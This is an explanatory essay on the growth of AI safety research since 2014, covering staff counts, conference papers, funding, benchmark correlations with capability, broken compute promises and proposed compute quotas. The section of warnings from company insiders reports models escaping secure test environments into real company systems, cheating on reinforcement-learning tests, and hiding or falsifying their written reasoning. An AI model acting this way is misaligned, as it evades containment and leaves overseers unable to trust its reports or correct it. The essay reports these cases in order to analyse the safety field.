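About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, compared with perhaps seven to fourteen in the narrow field of 2014. In 2026, one in twelve papers at leading machine learning conferences was about AI safety. The shortage that Hawking and his co-authors complained about has therefore eased a great deal. It is less clear that the risk has fallen, because AI has become far more capable over the same years and some safety staff at the leading companies say they are not keeping up.

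### People

The 2025 figure is a sum of guesses about the number of full-time equivalents at each organisation. The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, and based each guess on the organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. About 600 people worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from the compiler's 2022 estimates of 300 and 100.

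Some of this growth comes from better counting. About 290 of the non-technical staff on the 2025 list worked for organisations that already existed in 2022, when the compiler estimated the total number of non-technical staff at 100. Some of those organisations have hired since, but the first estimate probably missed many people. The increase in technical staff is more likely to be real. Organisations founded after 2022, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing group METR, employed about 240 technical researchers, which would account for most of the rise from 300 to 600.

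The 2025 total is probably still too low. It includes only 30 technical researchers at Google DeepMind, where one reader thought the safety team had more than 40. It includes 10 technical staff at Russell's centre at Berkeley, but a reader from the centre put the number at about 18. The list also leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. A third reader noticed that the new list had also raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the true number of technical researchers might be one and a half to two times the published one. Errors in the other direction look smaller. For example, the list counts 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, although a member of staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI.

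Capabilities research may have grown faster than safety research. A curve fitted to the list shows technical safety staff increasing by 21 per cent a year, while the number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, or grown by about 41 per cent a year. Because the curve assumes constant staff numbers, it overstates the early years and understates growth. But OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. Although many of them sell or support products, the company had nearly three times as many staff as the whole safety field by this count.

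A headcount cannot show how many people AI safety needs. Britain had about 690,900 full-time equivalent green jobs in 2023, over 600 times the world's AI safety staff, but many of those workers install and run equipment that others invented. The Apollo programme took some 400,000 people, while Newton worked out universal gravitation largely alone.

### Papers

Conference papers give a better idea of what mainstream researchers are doing. In 2026 a language model classified all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The four classes were the safety of advanced AI; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers in the safety class.

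| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, while the conferences as a whole grew less than fivefold. The 2026 count will rise because it doesn't yet include NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year. The share of papers about safety should change less, because it has been similar at all three conferences.

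Earlier estimates put safety at only 1 to 3 per cent of AI research. Much of the difference is due to timing, because the figures from the language model are also low for earlier years, at 1.0 per cent for 2022 and 1.5 per cent for 2023. The earlier estimates also covered AI publications in general, while these three conferences probably attract more of the researchers who work on the newest systems.

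The classifier classifies each paper by its abstract, so its results reflect how researchers describe their work as well as what they do. The conferences also miss much safety research, because researchers often publish it in workshops, company reports and blog posts. The table shows how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, but it is a poor guide to how much safety research there is.

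### Money and computing power

Grants for research on the risks of advanced AI came to about $111 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of this, or 57 per cent. Safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, cost perhaps another $32 million a year, according to a 2023 estimate that doubled each researcher's salary to cover overheads. The total of roughly $143 million is about 80 times what Farquhar found for 2014.

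The comparison is loose because the 2024 figure adds up grants, not spending. It counts some money twice, since Open Philanthropy helps pay for other funds on the list, but it leaves out most university research and the work governments do themselves. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, which is more than all the private grants of 2024, though spread over several years. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety over 2023 and 2024, and a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy.

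Spending on capabilities has also grown enormously. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, about 70 times the $143 million spent worldwide on safety. In 2014, the National Science Foundation's main AI division spent 106 times as much as the narrow safety field. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft's money covers several years and also pays for serving customers. But with a single deal that large, the 80-fold increase in safety spending doesn't show that safety has gained ground on capabilities.

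Safety gets a somewhat larger share of computing power, at least at one company. Anthropic used 6 per cent of its research computing for safety and about 16 times as much for other research. These figures cover only one week and depend on what the company classes as safety.

### A new subject or a wider label

People outside the established safety field now write most of the safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine papers were connected to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, a search of the full texts found such a connection for 150 of the 954 papers it could trace, or 16 per cent. The search used a fixed list of organisations and probably missed about a tenth of the connections, but correcting for that would raise the share only to about 17 per cent.

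On one reading, the campaign for safety research has succeeded. In 2014 the field consisted largely of two institutes funded by a few donors. It now attracts hundreds of researchers who know more about machine learning than the early groups did. They do not depend on those donors, so they can disagree with the founders without losing their funding. Open Philanthropy hoped for this result when it paid for a university centre in 2016.

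The other reading is that the "safety" label now covers more kinds of research. Language models became products, so much of the research needed to sell one now looks like safety research. The largest topics in the safety class are interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model (657 papers), and training models to behave as people want (457). A company would want some of that work done even if nobody worried about extinction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showed how loosely the term can be used when he told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", as Tech Brew reported in 2026.

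The classifier applied the same rules to every year, so a looser definition can't explain the growth. Researchers may have learned to mention safety in their abstracts. But even if every paper without a known connection to a safety funder is relabeled old work, papers with such a connection rose from 5 to 150, a 30-fold increase without counting NeurIPS, while the conferences grew less than fivefold. At least some of the growth is therefore real, though a connection to a safety funder doesn't guarantee that a paper bears on catastrophic risk.

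### Benchmarks that reward capability

A wider label would matter less if researchers could measure whether their work made AI safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether the field's standard benchmarks measure this. The title refers to presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

They first needed a single number for how capable each model was. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, put them in a matrix *B* with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to the same mean and variance. Then they found PC₁, the combination of tests along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its position along that line:

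capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*

This one number accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the test results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. They scored every benchmark so that a higher result meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
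|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages; used in experiments on supervising models | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harming others and seeking power in text-based games | −50% |
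| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

Ordinary capability tests agreed with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the first four benchmarks look much like capability tests themselves. A company could raise its score on them by training a larger model and then announce that its systems had become safer. The result for ETHICS is more believable because Dan Hendrycks, the paper's senior author, helped create that benchmark.

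Research using these benchmarks may still be useful despite the high correlations, because the study compared different models, while a researcher usually compares two ways of training or supervising the same one. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, can separate good methods from bad ones on a single model. Across chat models, it correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent.

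The objection is stronger for scalable oversight, one of the five "concrete problems" of 2016. Researchers use QuALITY's hard questions to test whether a weaker supervisor can get the truth out of a stronger model. A strong model's ability to answer the questions well does not show whether the supervision works. Ren and colleagues respond that, in practice, many methods developed on these questions just improve the answers, and that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean techniques for making models better at mathematics.

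More optimistically, if models become better at recognising moral considerations as they grow more capable, that part of the problem may need little research of its own. But models can recognise what is right without doing it, and the two benchmarks in the table with negative correlations measure behaviour. More capable models more often told users what they wanted to hear. If the field concentrated on the first four benchmarks, researchers could report steady progress while such behaviour got worse.

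The models in the study are old, and later ones may show a different pattern. The study also tested benchmarks, not papers, so its results can't show what share of the 2,328 papers is capabilities research presented as safety research. Its most useful recommendation, which takes little effort to follow, is that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark should report how closely it tracks capability.

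### What became of the 2023 promises

The 2015 open letter had avoided the word "extinction". In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) lists among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Hinton and Bengio. Unlike the 2015 letter, the statement was hard to sign without taking the danger of extinction seriously. But it did not call for money, research or restraint, so a company could sign it without changing what it did.

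That July, OpenAI made a more specific promise, to give a new "Superalignment" team 20 per cent of its computing power over four years. It disbanded the team in less than a year. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that amount. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

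The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. On the last reading, providing 1 or 2 per cent in the first year would not have broken the promise, but the company dissolved the team before it could receive the rest. Because the promise covered only the computing power secured by mid-2023, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 per cent of the total three years later.

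The team had about 25 members when it closed. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They preferred rigorous testing of the models under development to theories about how to control later ones. That preference is defensible, since practical work on existing systems has held up better than theory. But it does not explain why a team that was running experiments could not get the chips it had been promised.

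Days later, Bengio and colleagues called in *Science* for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Anthropic's 6 per cent is less than a fifth of that share, though it covers only computing power, which is one part of a budget. In a 2023 survey, 70 per cent of AI researchers wanted society to give safety more priority, so opinion in the field was not the main obstacle. The chips were controlled by executives who were competing to build better models, not by the researchers who wanted a larger share for safety.

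### Proposals to make the share compulsory

By 2026 some of the calls were for government intervention. In July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other leading laboratories, including some senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

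The following week, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed rules based on the idea. One option would require each leading company to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities, so safety would get at least five times as much. The laboratory in Gan's model starts with ten units for capabilities for every one for safety.

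A rule like this needs someone to decide what counts as safety research, and the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could. Companies know far more about their own work than inspectors do, and most projects probably advance both safety and capabilities. The group proposes requiring each company to publish all the code and results from the computing it devotes to safety. Any capabilities research a company hid there would then help its competitors as much as itself, though it alone would pay for the work. Inspectors would only have to check that the company had published the work.

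A company that had to publish its safety research might keep its newest methods out of the experiments for fear of giving them away, and people would then learn less about the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions to publication. It would first require companies to devote at least about 5 per cent of their computing power to safety research, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities in practice. The minimum would rise to about 25 per cent once the arrangement seemed to work. Even then, the group assumes that the safety research would speed up capabilities as much as using another 5 per cent of computing power on them directly.

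IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposed that the government intervene only once a company does too much of the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. The government would define those kinds of research and set the threshold in advance. If a company crossed it, incentives would push its resources towards putting existing AI to use, making models safer or helping society withstand the effects. This approach has little downside if the danger never appears, but it relies on people noticing in time that a company has crossed the threshold.

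Reserving a fixed share of resources for safety research does not guarantee that the research reduces risk. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly, for example by requiring each company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors. Companies would then get no credit for safety research that achieved nothing. The group admits that this requires competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies, and that even 1 per cent is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours.

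### Warnings from inside the companies

OpenAI adopted new safety practices in August 2026 after finding that its upcoming Astra model might pose critical cybersecurity risks. It slowed the model's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities advanced faster than safety. Anthropic said it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

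Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, was less confident. He told Fortune (2026) in September that researchers could not yet align such models reliably and had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He cited models from several developers that had broken out of secure test environments and into the systems of real companies without being asked to. In his experience, more senior employees were more worried.

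*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release the strongest internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in tests. The sources said that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, also teaches it to cheat when cheating scores higher. They also said that researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought these problems were solvable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

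Most of Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be the most likely to talk to a reporter. Outsiders also can't check the account by examining unreleased models. But Marks spoke under his own name, and Anthropic's head of alignment had written publicly in September that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI and Anthropic did not reject the account in their replies. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

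These accounts suggest that the field has grown without solving the central problem of the 2014 article. The research did produce some of the methods that exposed cheating and hidden reasoning, and without them the companies might have released the models before learning of the trouble. The accounts do not explain why the problem remains unsolved. The effort may have been too small for the speed of development, in which case more computing power and more time would help. Or the problem may be too hard for any feasible amount of research, in which case the employees who want training to stop have the better argument.

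### Which work is now neglected

AI safety is less neglected overall than it was, but some parts of it remain neglected. In the *Expert Survey* of AI safety and security research priorities, 53 experts rated 105 technical research areas by importance and tractability. They favoured early warning and monitoring (including tests for dangerous capabilities and deception) and better oversight of AI agents. Conference papers have a different emphasis.

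| Topic | Safety papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Training models to behave as people want | 457 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Control | 9 |

Dangerous-capability tests, monitoring and deception together account for about 6 per cent of the papers. Conference papers miss some of this work because testing groups often publish their own reports. The 2025 headcount lists three such groups, with about 100 full-time technical staff between them, a sixth of the total. Control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is working against its operators, as Mills's sources feared, looks neglected on both measures. Two organisations in the headcount are devoted to control, with 11 people between them, though researchers at the large companies also work on it.

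Others think the largest gap is outside the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable AI to be widely available, so making one company's models safe will not be enough. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part, and call societal resilience "the most neglected component today". They made this claim while announcing a new institute that will work on resilience, so they have a stake in it, as Tegmark had in 2014.

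*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many existing approaches try to manage risk by changing how companies develop and release models. It argued that society should also prepare for the harmful uses that get through, and included loss of control to AI decision-makers among its examples. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* also argues that society needs more preparation. For every dollar spent on making AI more capable, it says, only a tiny fraction goes to the institutions, schools and civic bodies that have to adapt to it, and even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm in an unprepared society.

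None of the three gives a figure for global spending on resilience, and any figure would depend on what it included, as the count of safety research did in 2014. Cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness both make society more resilient to AI, and governments spend heavily on them. If that spending is included, resilience may be the best-funded defence. Kapoor and colleagues' view is more plausible for work that prepares for what AI will soon be able to do, such as helping a hospital or a small bank withstand attacks that only a skilled team could have mounted a few years ago.

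Resilience works best against misuse and accidents, because people can still respond to them. It offers less protection against a system that can outthink its defenders, so it can't replace research on control. Companies would do much of the research on alignment training without outside funding, because it helps them make models that please their customers. They have less commercial reason to work on resilience or control, since a hospital's defences earn an AI company nothing and control methods that slow a model down may reduce its sales. Public money and philanthropy are therefore likely to add more in these two areas than in alignment training, which is already the subject of many conference papers.
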